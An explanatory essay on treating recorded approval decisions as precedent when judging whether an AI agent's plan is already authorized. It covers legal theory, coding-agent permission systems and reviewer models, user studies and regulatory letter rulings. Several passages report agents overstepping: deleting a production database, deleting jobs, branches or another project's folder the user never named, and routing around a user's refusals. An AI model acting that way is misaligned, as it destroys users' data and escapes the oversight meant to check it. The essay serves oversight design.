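# Using past rulings as precedent when deciding whether an AI plan is already authorized

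## Borderline plans and the choice to keep rulings

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that carries weight in a later, similar case. Precedent can also help people oversee AI agents, which are AI models with tools for running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's operators often approve some kinds of action in advance. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, then has to decide whether that approval covers a particular plan. Sometimes the answer is unclear, but the reviewer rules anyway. The operators can then discard the ruling, or keep it and give it weight the next time a similar plan comes up.

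A plan here is an action, or series of actions, that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. An authorization class is a kind of action that the operators have approved in advance, so plans in that class do not need full review. A plan is borderline when the wording of the class does not make clear whether the plan is covered.

### Why operators approve whole classes

This kind of review needs a gap between proposing an action and carrying it out. Eric Drexler (2023), of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for designing systems with such a gap. In what he calls an open agency, generative models draft several plans, separate critics compare them and help people choose, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The plan has to be described in a form the next component can act on, so people can often read it too, and they can easily reject one that is badly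 explained. An agent that plans and acts in a single opaque process gives operators no chance to check the plan first. But one very capable model could fill all the roles in an open agency, so the gap alone doesn't make the check independent.

Agents built on language models already have a version of this gap. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned core connected by a symbolic interface to an engineered runtime, the ordinary software that executes commands. Every request must cross that interface, so software can hold it there for review. The paper lists governance among the benefits of the split and bottlenecks among its drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a working system in which a second model judges a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. That model sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but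 not the agent's commentary, because the designers did not want the agent to persuade the second model to approve a command.

Having users review every action is slow, and past some point it also makes their review worse. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the resulting load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In the company's own experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

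So operators exempt whole kinds of action from review. Claude Code allows file reads without consulting the second model because reading changes nothing, and edits inside the project folder because people can inspect them later through version control. Users add their own exemptions, usually as "always allow" rules. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, hated minding approval prompts so much that one of them built a substitute. It used a small model to check each pending action, approve about 90 percent as routine and send anything sensitive to a person.

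### Where the wording runs out

Suppose a company adopts the class "the operations agent may delete data from non-production systems". Production systems are those that customers depend on. Non-production systems are copies that engineers use for development and testing, including staging systems, where they rehearse a change before release. Most plans are easy to sort. Clearing temporary files from a test server is inside the class, and deleting the live billing database is outside it. A plan to delete a copy of real customer records from a staging server is harder to sort.

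The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought every general rule would leave cases like this. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are harder because they share only some features with the plain case, and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart later called this open texture. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives two reasons why better drafting can reduce open texture but not remove it. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not imagined. Whoever banned vehicles to keep the park quiet never weighed quiet against the pleasure children take in electric toy cars. A decision about the toy car therefore makes both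 the rule's aim and the meaning of "vehicle" more definite.

Lon Fuller raised a different difficulty, which Schauer (2008) recounts. Some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but it is doubtful that a rule about traffic and noise should keep it out. A permission to delete things raises the opposite worry, that a plan can fit the words but be something the operators would never have allowed. Such a plan is not strictly borderline, because the wording covers it, and a reviewer needs the authority to look past the wording to stop it.

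Sometimes the wording of an authorization class is clear but the facts are hidden. In April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task in a staging environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, reprinted the agent's explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume (a unit of cloud storage) would affect only staging, and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. No authorization class failed here, since nobody had given this agent permission to delete anything. Still, a reviewer applying the class above would have let the deletion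 through, because on the agent's description it was a staging deletion and so counted as "non-production".

Reviewers therefore need to consider more than the system's label. In the running example, they look at six factors, which are recorded facts that count for or against treating a plan as authorized.

| For approval | Against approval |
|---|---|
| p1: the data is recoverable from a snapshot | c1: the data contains customer records |
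| p2: the same task created the data | c2: another team uses the data |
| p3: the user's request names the data | c3: the plan deletes several systems at once |

The list is invented, but most of it resembles incidents and rules that Anthropic describes. When one user told an agent "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had not named that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base). The agent started to delete the shared remote branches, which could not be undone, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

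The borderline plan arises when an engineer asks the operations agent to test a new layout for the company's bookings database. The agent copies the bookings table to a staging server, runs the test and proposes to delete the copy. A snapshot exists (p1), the agent made the copy during this task (p2), and the copy contains real customer records (c1). The other three factors are absent. The wording does not help much, because the server is non-production but the data came from production. The reviewer approves the plan in a decision we will call Ruling A.

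### Three ways to treat a borderline plan

The easiest option is to forget Ruling A. People mostly treat their own past decisions this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes that a person who decided one way last year feels free to think again, unless somebody has relied on the earlier choice. Forgetting limits the damage from a mistaken ruling to a single occasion. However, every similar plan then needs a full review, and two reviewers, or one model on two occasions, may read "non-production" differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the same instability in models that apply written principles. A model might read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm, then later include harm to reputation, even though the rule hasn't changed.

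The operators could instead rewrite the class, for instance by adding "including copies of production data that the agent itself has made". Reviewers could then apply the new words without looking anything up. When He and colleagues tested this approach on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they found that revising ambiguous rules made a panel of interpreters more consistent in their judgments, although a panel can still agree on a bad reading. Hart's objection also applies, because a rule written in response to one case settles other cases that nobody has examined. For example, the new clause would cover a copy that another team has since begun to use, and an exception for shared copies would need its own borderline decisions.

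Or they could record Ruling A as a precedent. This settles one plan, leaves the wording of the class unchanged, and gives later reviewers something to reason from, though it is less definite than a rule. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, adopts an old dictionary definition on which a precedent may serve later cases as an example or as a rule. Examples are hard to interpret because they don't show which details matter. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how it is done. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand and whether it matters where the hat goes afterwards. A reviewer who looks at Ruling A has to work out whether the bookings table, the staging server and the age of the snapshot matter.

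He and colleagues list precedent among the legal devices for consistency and say that the methods developers use to train models on written principles largely lack comparable devices. They built and tested two remedies, rewriting the rules and adding instructions on how to interpret them, so their results leave open whether a stock of recorded rulings would work as well.

### What following a ruling involves

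A precedent can be binding or persuasive. Later decision-makers must respect a binding precedent even when they are convinced it was wrong, but a persuasive one has only as much weight as its reasoning, and the care behind it, justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between practical authority, by which a decision partly makes the law, and theoretical authority, by which a decision gives good reason to believe the law already was as the court found it. If Ruling A is binding, the class now includes plans like the bookings copy because the reviewer decided so. If Ruling A is only persuasive, it is evidence of where the boundary already was, and a reviewer who doubts that evidence can reexamine the question.

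A higher court's decisions commonly bind the courts below it, but not the reverse. An operator could copy this by making an engineer's rulings binding on a model reviewer and treating the model's own rulings as only persuasive.

A court can decline to follow even a binding precedent if the new case differs from it in a way that matters, which is called distinguishing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away property held for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan, and the court may let that person keep it. The new ruling must keep the old one's conditions and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. A reviewer could distinguish Ruling A in the same way. If a copy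 has p1, p2 and c1 but another team now uses it (c2), the reviewer could refuse the deletion because of c2 and leave Ruling A standing. Formal models of constraint are attempts to define exactly when distinguishing is allowed.

A court goes further when it overrules a precedent, ending its force because it was wrongly decided. Not every court can do this, and those that can usually require more than disagreement, such as a showing that the earlier decision was plainly wrong. Precedent can therefore be more or less binding. Caputo cites the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, where the majority described adherence to precedent as a norm but "not an inexorable command".

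### The record of Ruling A

Many decisions are not worth keeping as precedents. Most court cases are decided by settling a dispute about what happened, and they settle nothing for anyone else. If the only doubt about the bookings copy had been whether a snapshot existed, checking the storage system would have answered it. Ruling A is a candidate for keeping because the reviewer had to decide what the class covers. When a court decides a question of that kind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides its judgment into five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the parties. A record for an AI plan needs equivalents of these and a few things that judges can usually do without.

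| Field | Entry for Ruling A |
|---|---|
| Question | Does "data from non-production systems" cover a copy of production data on a staging server? |
| Facts | The agent copied the bookings table to a staging server for a layout test, which has finished. The copy contains real customer records. A snapshot from the same morning is on separate storage. Access logs show no other users. |
| Factors | Present: p1, p2, c1. Checked and absent: p3, c2, c3. |
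| Outcome | Approved: the class covers this plan. |
| Reason | The agent made the copy for this task, and the snapshot can restore it if the deletion proves to be a mistake. |
| Conditions | The snapshot stays on separate storage for 30 days. The agent deletes this copy and nothing else. |
| Versions | Agent model 4.1, deletion tool 2.3, snapshot tool 1.8 |
| Date | 2 March 2026 |
| Reviewer | On-call database engineer, by name |

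The record needs both facts and factors. Factors make rulings easy to compare, but the comparison is only as reliable as the facts behind it. "Recoverable from a snapshot" shows why. PocketOS had backups, but Crane found that the cloud provider, Railway, stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. A reviewer who had marked p1 in that case would have been wrong, and only a note of where the snapshot was stored would have exposed the error. The entry "checked and absent" guards against a related mistake. If the record omitted c2, a later reader could not tell whether the copy had no other users or nobody had looked.

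The reason matters most when someone has to decide how broadly the ruling applies. In a case familiar to lawyers, a court held a manufacturer liable to a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The outcome alone is consistent with a rule about beverages, about things people consume, or about any article that can injure if carelessly made, so readers have to use the court's reasoning to choose among them. Ruling A could likewise concern booking tables, test copies, or anything an agent has made for itself. The stated reason supports a fairly wide reading and ties it to the snapshot.

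The record of a ruling should include versions and dates because the tools involved change. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway later restored the PocketOS data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The same command was easier to undo after that change, so a ruling made before it would be a poor guide to later plans, and a ruling made after it a poor guide to earlier ones, unless the reader knew when the ruling was made.

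Even with all this on file, a later reviewer could give Ruling A too much weight. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the model let 17 percent of them through, about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the consent covered the action. Sometimes it had taken an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one, and Anthropic commented that "one approval isn't a pattern". The sample is small, and those approvals were events in a session with no reasons or conditions attached, so they are a reason for caution about precedents more than a test of them. Suppose the operations agent finishes another job and proposes to delete another copy of customer data from another staging server. The reviewer searches the files, finds Ruling A, and has to decide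 whether it should count.

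## How one approval becomes a standing permission in current AI agents

Current coding agents usually let a user save an approval as a rule. Later actions that match the rule then run without anyone comparing them with the action the user first approved. The rule seldom includes the facts of that first case or the user's reasons for approving it.

### From a click to a rule

A permission prompt usually offers two kinds of approval. "Allow once" covers only the action on the screen. "Always allow", which appears in Claude Code as "Yes, don't ask again", creates a standing permission. Users can also write rules themselves. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching actions run, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same three kinds of rule under slightly different names. A Codex rule matches the opening words of a command, so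 a rule for "gh pr view", which displays a proposed code change, covers every command that starts with those words. Codex's terminal interface saves rules to a personal file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules*).

Suppose the plan behind Ruling A had appeared as an approval prompt and the engineer had clicked "always allow". The software might have saved a rule allowing every command that deletes a table on the staging server. The rule would contain nothing about the snapshot, who made the copy or who else was using it. If the agent tried to delete a copy that another team relied on a week later, the rule would allow it. The click has the same effect as rewriting the authorization class, but it takes a second, is based on one case and involves no drafting.

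Claude Code has a partial safeguard. According to Anthropic, it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show the user everything the new rule would allow. Users can also add a note to the agent when they answer a prompt, but the note is only about that one action.

### The order of checks in auto mode

In auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions, saved rules still apply first. Anthropic describes a fixed order of steps, and the first step that matches an action decides it.

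1. Claude Code looks for a matching allow, ask or deny rule, which normally settles the matter. There are exceptions: no allow rule can approve the deletion of certain critical folders, for example.
2. It approves actions that only read, and most edits inside the working directory.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model.
4. If that model blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

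An old approval can therefore settle a case before the reviewing model looks at it. To limit this, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules when a user enters auto mode and restores them when the user leaves. These include rules that permit any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and rules that permit any Python program. Narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through if the rule's author did not anticipate the dangerous part of the command. Operators can suspend every shell allow rule, but this slows the agent because the reviewing model has to check more commands.

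The reviewing model has its own ranking of rules. Some blocks are absolute, while others can be overridden by exceptions that the operators have written or by a message in which the user directly describes the action. For example, a user can authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, by asking the agent to force-push a particular branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

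Such an approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. A prohibition lasts longer, so if a user says "don't push", the reviewing model should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code doesn't save the ban as a rule. The model rereads the conversation at each check, so the ban can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message containing it.

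After a mistaken block, Anthropic advises users to state their intent if the action is a one-off, or to add an allow rule if they want the command to run without review from now on. Users can also list a destination as trusted. None of these options treats the earlier decision as a persuasive precedent, which would carry some weight in the next case without settling it.

### How much thought goes into an approval

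A past approval is good evidence only if the person who gave it thought about it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes, because the button for rejecting a plan keeps the agent planning and prompts the user for changes. Even so, the gap suggests that decisions about plans would make better precedents than decisions about single commands.

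The Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, which had 1,053 paid testers, suggests that some approvals deserve little weight. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual. But if the same decline occurs in ordinary work, approvals people give late in a long session deserve very little weight.

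The rules that users write by hand are often very broad. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and that another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a handwritten shell rule has one that is close to unlimited, the kind that auto mode suspends.

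Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to grant an agent permission. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approve requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring once the requests looked familiar. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures could well be higher. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that designers shouldn't treat them as proof of a lasting preference.

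Refusals can be hard to interpret too. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and took a different route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A refusal might mean "don't run this command" or "don't try to do this at all", and an entry that records only "denied" could mean either.

### Saving the scope of an approval

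*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research prototype that saves more of the context of each approval. It was built for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as email and file search. Under that standard, programs often attach a permission to a tool's name. A user might always allow file search so that the agent can find a price list in the sales folder, and the agent could then use the same permission to search the user's entire home directory.

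ConLeash intercepts each call to a tool before it runs. A language model first translates the call into a boundary with four parts:

- the input scope (*i*), which can be one file, its folder or the whole machine
- the output destination (*o*), such as the agent's working context, an internal network or the public internet
- the sensitivity of the data (*s*)
- the effects (*E*), a set that may include reading, writing, deleting and running programs

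A conventional logic program then compares the new boundary with those the user has approved. A call with boundary (*i*, *o*, *s*, *E*) falls inside an approved boundary (*i′*, *o′*, *s′*, *E′*) only if

*i* ⊑ *i′*, *o* ⊑ *o′*, *s* ⊆ *s′* and *E* ⊆ *E′*,

where ⊑ means "is no wider than" and ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". All four conditions must hold, so a call that is narrower in three respects and wider in the fourth still needs approval. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in the sales folder into its working context:

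| Later call | Comparison with the approved boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Inside on all four parts | Runs |
| Search the home directory | Wider input scope | User decides |
| Email a price list to a customer | Different output destination | User decides |
| Delete a file in the folder | Deletion is not an approved effect | User decides |

When a call falls outside every approved boundary, ConLeash lets the user choose how broad a new rule should be, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. If two equally specific rules conflict, it asks the user. Users can also state absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. To enforce these prohibitions, ConLeash tracks sensitive data from step to step, so an archive made by compressing a sensitive file also counts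 as sensitive.

The comparison resembles what lawyers call a fortiori reasoning, since a call that goes no further than an approved one is also approved. The boy watching his father take off his hat can't tell which details of the example matter. ConLeash addresses this problem by asking the user to choose the relevant details from a short menu.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model had generated and the researchers had checked. ConLeash made the correct decision at 98.2 percent of the 3,538 steps. It let through 98.3 percent of the calls that were within bounds and caught 99.4 percent of those that were not. Most errors arose when the language model translated calls into descriptions for the logic program, which is consistent but can compare only those descriptions. For instance, the model sometimes described two similar calls differently,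 and the user then got an unnecessary prompt.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Li and colleagues counted 291 calls that crossed an earlier boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode approved the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a direct one, because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while ConLeash checks for actions that exceed past consent. They also labeled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. The result therefore shows that ConLeash detects crossings as its designers defined them, but not how many of the 291 calls the six developers would have refused.

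In the user study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "always allow" to get rid of prompts. They chose a standing permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash, which limited the scope of each one, and in 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. Earlier consent covered 41.9 percent of calls, so the user didn't have to decide again. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 said they would trust ConLeash over a reviewing model if the model approved an action that ConLeash would ask about. ConLeash was the cautious option in that question and the model was the convenient one, so some participants may have been choosing caution more than ConLeash itself.

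The four parts still leave out much of what mattered in Ruling A. ConLeash could record that the agent wanted to delete a particular copy containing sensitive data, but not the snapshot (p1) or use by another team (c2). It would therefore treat two deletions alike even if only one could be undone. It also cannot express a permission that lasts only for today.

### Rules written before the cases arrive

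Users could instead decide what they want before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

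One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions itself and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

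| Group | Overreach blocked | Average prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Review by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some later participants only for the standing-rules group, which weakens the randomization. The result was similar in the original randomized sample, but that sample included only 16 people with standing rules.

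The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves when prompted. They chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad, since a "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport that the task required. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the experiment was overreach. They could not know in advance what would come up, so they put off deciding. It is unclear why they then approved more than the other groups did. They were prompted only about actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so the approval rates in the last column aren't strictly comparable across groups.

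This is not evidence against precedent, because participants wrote the rules before the day began, for whole categories, without a particular case to decide. A ruling comes after someone has looked at a real plan, and it covers less. Decisions also did not carry over during the experiment, so a participant who refused to buy the lounge pass could not make that refusal count when the travel insurance came up. Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in repeated answers to "ask" prompts and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Someone who keeps approving messages to one colleague, for example, might agree to a permission for that colleague alone. That would be much closer to building on past rulings, but the experiment did not test it.

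### Predicting the next decision from past ones

Software can also use past decisions to predict what a person would say next. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether a futuristic personal assistant should share personal data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. Each person saw 20 scenarios and could answer "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only that time.

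The predictor combined a language model with a recommendation algorithm similar to those that suggest films. The language model received a description of the person and a list of their earlier decisions. The recommendation algorithm looked for people with similar histories and supplied their likely decisions as further examples. Wu and colleagues then tested the predictor on questions they had held back.

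The predictor was right 85.1 percent of the time, and its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent on the 25.9 percent of requests where it was most confident. With no history, it was right 66.9 percent of the time, and decisions from one to four earlier scenarios raised that to 77.7 percent. About 69 percent of the decisions in the data were approvals, so a program that always predicted "share" would have done slightly better than the predictor without history, which suggests that nearly all the useful information came from past decisions.

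The study is less informative about borderline cases because Wu and colleagues left out every answer that applied only to the current request. People wanted to keep deciding those requests for themselves. Prediction accuracy was also poor where people disagreed with one another, falling to 59.1 percent for payment details. The predictor was right only 49 percent of the time about one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. When the recommendation algorithm supplied a wrong example, the language model tended to follow it.

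Predicting a decision is also different from making a good one. The assistant sometimes asked for data it did not need, and when participants mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A perfect predictor of their choices would make the same mistake on their behalf. A reviewer can reject a precedent if its reasoning was bad, but this predictor works from a list of earlier choices that doesn't include the reasons for them.

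### What would make these permissions precedents

Some of the missing pieces exist in rudimentary form. Codex rules have an optional justification field, which Vaughan lists as empty by default. One example rule from OpenAI requires a prompt before viewing code changes, and its justification, "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval", restates the decision. By contrast, a later reviewer who reads the reason in Ruling A learns to check who made the copy and whether a snapshot can restore it.

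Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a company can keep permission settings under version control and distribute them to all its developers, and Codex has a similar arrangement for teams. Developers who receive a shared rule can see what it permits, but not what case prompted it or whether its author studied that case or approved it by reflex after many other prompts. Attackers could also exploit sharing, so Claude Code ignores instructions for the reviewing model that come from a project's own settings files. Otherwise, anyone who contributed to the project could slip in an exception.

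Distinguishing a new case from an earlier one is harder to reproduce. A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, but these test whether the author wrote the pattern correctly. If several Codex rules match a command, the strictest one wins, so a user can make exceptions to a broad permission but not to a broad refusal. ConLeash is more flexible because a narrow rule prevails over a broad one, whether it permits or refuses, unless the user has made a prohibition absolute. But it can distinguish two cases only if its boundaries can describe the difference.

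Claude Code's exceptions for the reviewing model are written in ordinary language, so an operator could distinguish almost any case. The operator might write that the agent may delete a staging copy it has made unless another team is using the copy. But the reviewing model may lack the facts needed to apply that exception. By default, Claude Code's own requests to the model leave out the output of the agent's commands, to keep hostile text in files and web pages away from it. The model could not tell whether another team was using the copy unless the user or the operator's own software passed on what the access logs contained.

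## How regulators issue case rulings and limit who may rely on them

In several US government offices, someone can describe a plan before carrying it out, and officials answer in writing about that plan alone. The office keeps the answer on file with the facts behind it. This is nearly the reverse of a saved permission in a coding agent, which is a rule stored without a case. The offices differ mainly in what they let other people do with the answer.

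### The no-action letter, step by step

The best-known example is the no-action letter issued by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. A company that isn't sure whether its plan would break securities law can describe the plan to the staff. If they are satisfied, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement action against the company on the facts described. According to *No Action Letters*, the SEC's explanation for investors, the staff sometimes let other people rely on a letter if their facts are "substantially similar". The staff also reserve the right to change their position.

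*Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications* (eCFR), an SEC rule dating from 1970, requires staff to make each request and reply public as soon as practicable. A requester can ask for up to 120 days of confidentiality. If the staff intend to deny confidentiality, the requester has 30 days to withdraw the request, in which case the staff don't answer it. The requester must also list every section and rule involved at the top of the request and send an extra copy for each one, presumably to make the paper files easier to sort.

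A great many of these letters concern a single rule. Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder with a fairly small stake put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, using the company's own proxy materials (the documents that ask shareholders for their votes). The company can exclude a proposal if the shareholder has missed a procedural requirement or if one of 13 other grounds applies. One ground is that the proposal concerns the company's ordinary business, a phrase that leaves at least as much room for argument as "non-production" does. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14* (2001) sets out the process:

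1. The company sends the SEC its reasons for excluding the proposal, at least 80 days before it files its final proxy materials, and gives the shareholder a copy.
2. The shareholder may reply.
3. The staff analyze the earlier letters that the two sides cite, and may look for others.
4. The staff answer either that there appears to be some basis for the company's view or that they cannot concur.

The company must justify excluding a proposal, and the staff consider only the grounds it raises, which makes the letters easy to misread later. In February 2000 the utility PG&E tried to exclude a proposal for independent directors on three board committees. It argued only that the shareholder had not met the ownership requirement, and the staff disagreed. Less than a year later PG&E faced a virtually identical proposal, argued that it had no power to carry out the proposal, and won. Two months after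 that, General Motors made a similar argument and lost, because its shareholder had asked for a transition as seats came open.

Someone who looked up only the topic and the outcomes would think the staff had contradicted themselves. The first letter doesn't establish that PG&E had the power to do what the shareholder wanted, because nobody had raised the point. Ruling A has a milder version of this problem. Its record lists the factors the reviewer checked, but a later reader can't tell whether anyone considered, say, a legal duty to keep the data.

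The SEC staff say they do not issue "rulings" or "decisions" on these proposals. In standard wording attached to its replies, the SEC has said that only a court can decide whether a company must include a proposal. The losing side also has little chance of an appeal. After the staff let the supermarket company Kroger exclude a proposal from the National Center for Public Policy Research, the Center sued the SEC. An appeals court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Proskauer's *On Procedural Grounds, the 5th Circuit Rules in SEC's Favor*.

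In practice, people treated the letters as final anyway. Gerber and Gim (2026) recall in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* that companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting all accepted the outcome, even when they disagreed with it.

### Tax rulings that nobody else may cite

Before filing a return that depends on how the law treats a transaction, a taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling on that treatment. The IRS relies on the taxpayer's facts but can check them later. In a ruling on a merger, which the website Ezel reposted as *Private Letter Ruling 202611002* (2026), the IRS said it had not verified the facts, which the taxpayer had supplied under penalty of perjury, but might do so in an audit.

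The IRS releases new rulings to the public every Friday, but federal law forbids people to use or cite them as precedent, according to the IRS's *Written Determinations* page. Congress imposed this bar in 1976, partly because the IRS would have had to review each ruling much more carefully if other taxpayers could rely on it. Tax lawyers still read the rulings for clues to how the IRS thinks.

The taxpayer who requested a ruling gets more protection. In 2026 the IRS revoked a 2019 ruling about whether a change in accounting method could bring extra investment tax credits. Under the procedure included in Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward*, a revocation applies retroactively to every tax year still open unless the IRS limits it. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026) reports that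 the IRS limited this one to protect a taxpayer who had relied on the ruling. A taxpayer who had misstated the important facts could not normally expect the same treatment.

### Health-care opinions that protect only the requester

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services issues advisory opinions on health-care fraud. A hospital might ask, for example, whether giving patients free transport would count as an illegal payment for their business. Under 42 CFR part 1008, the requester must certify that its facts are true and complete. The opinion binds both the department and the requester, which makes it a firmer promise than a no-action letter.

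The inspector general publishes the opinion, but only those who joined the request may rely on it. Another hospital with an identical transport scheme can't introduce the opinion as evidence that its own scheme is lawful. The inspector general can also rescind an opinion. A requester that disclosed everything and acted in good faith is protected for what it has already done, as long as it stops promptly when told.

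### Opinions that bind the rest of the executive branch

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows. David Barron, who then led the office, set out its practice in a 2010 memorandum. Agencies treat OLC's advice as controlling. Much like a court, the office gives its past opinions great weight and does not depart from them lightly. It usually asks the agency requesting an opinion for a detailed memorandum of the agency's views, and more than one senior lawyer reviews the draft opinion.

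Even a careful ruling can rest on wrong facts. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the CIA that a set of interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, would not violate the federal law against torture. It limited the advice to the facts the CIA had supplied. The CIA's inspector general found in 2004 that interrogators had not used waterboarding as the CIA had described, so the approval did not cover what they did. In January 2009 President Obama ordered officials to stop relying on the interrogation opinions the department had issued since September 2001.

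### What each design would do with Ruling A

| | SEC no-action letter | Tax private letter ruling | Health-care advisory opinion | OLC opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it? | The requester, and sometimes others with substantially similar facts | The taxpayer who asked | Only those who joined the request | Agencies across the executive branch |
| Must later cases follow it? | No, but staff consider earlier letters | No, and nobody may cite it as precedent | No | Ordinarily yes, unless OLC finds good reason to depart |
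| What if the facts were misstated? | The letter gives no protection | The IRS can revoke it retroactively | The opinion gives no protection | The advice does not apply |
| Who can withdraw it? | SEC staff | The IRS | The inspector general | OLC, the attorney general or the president |

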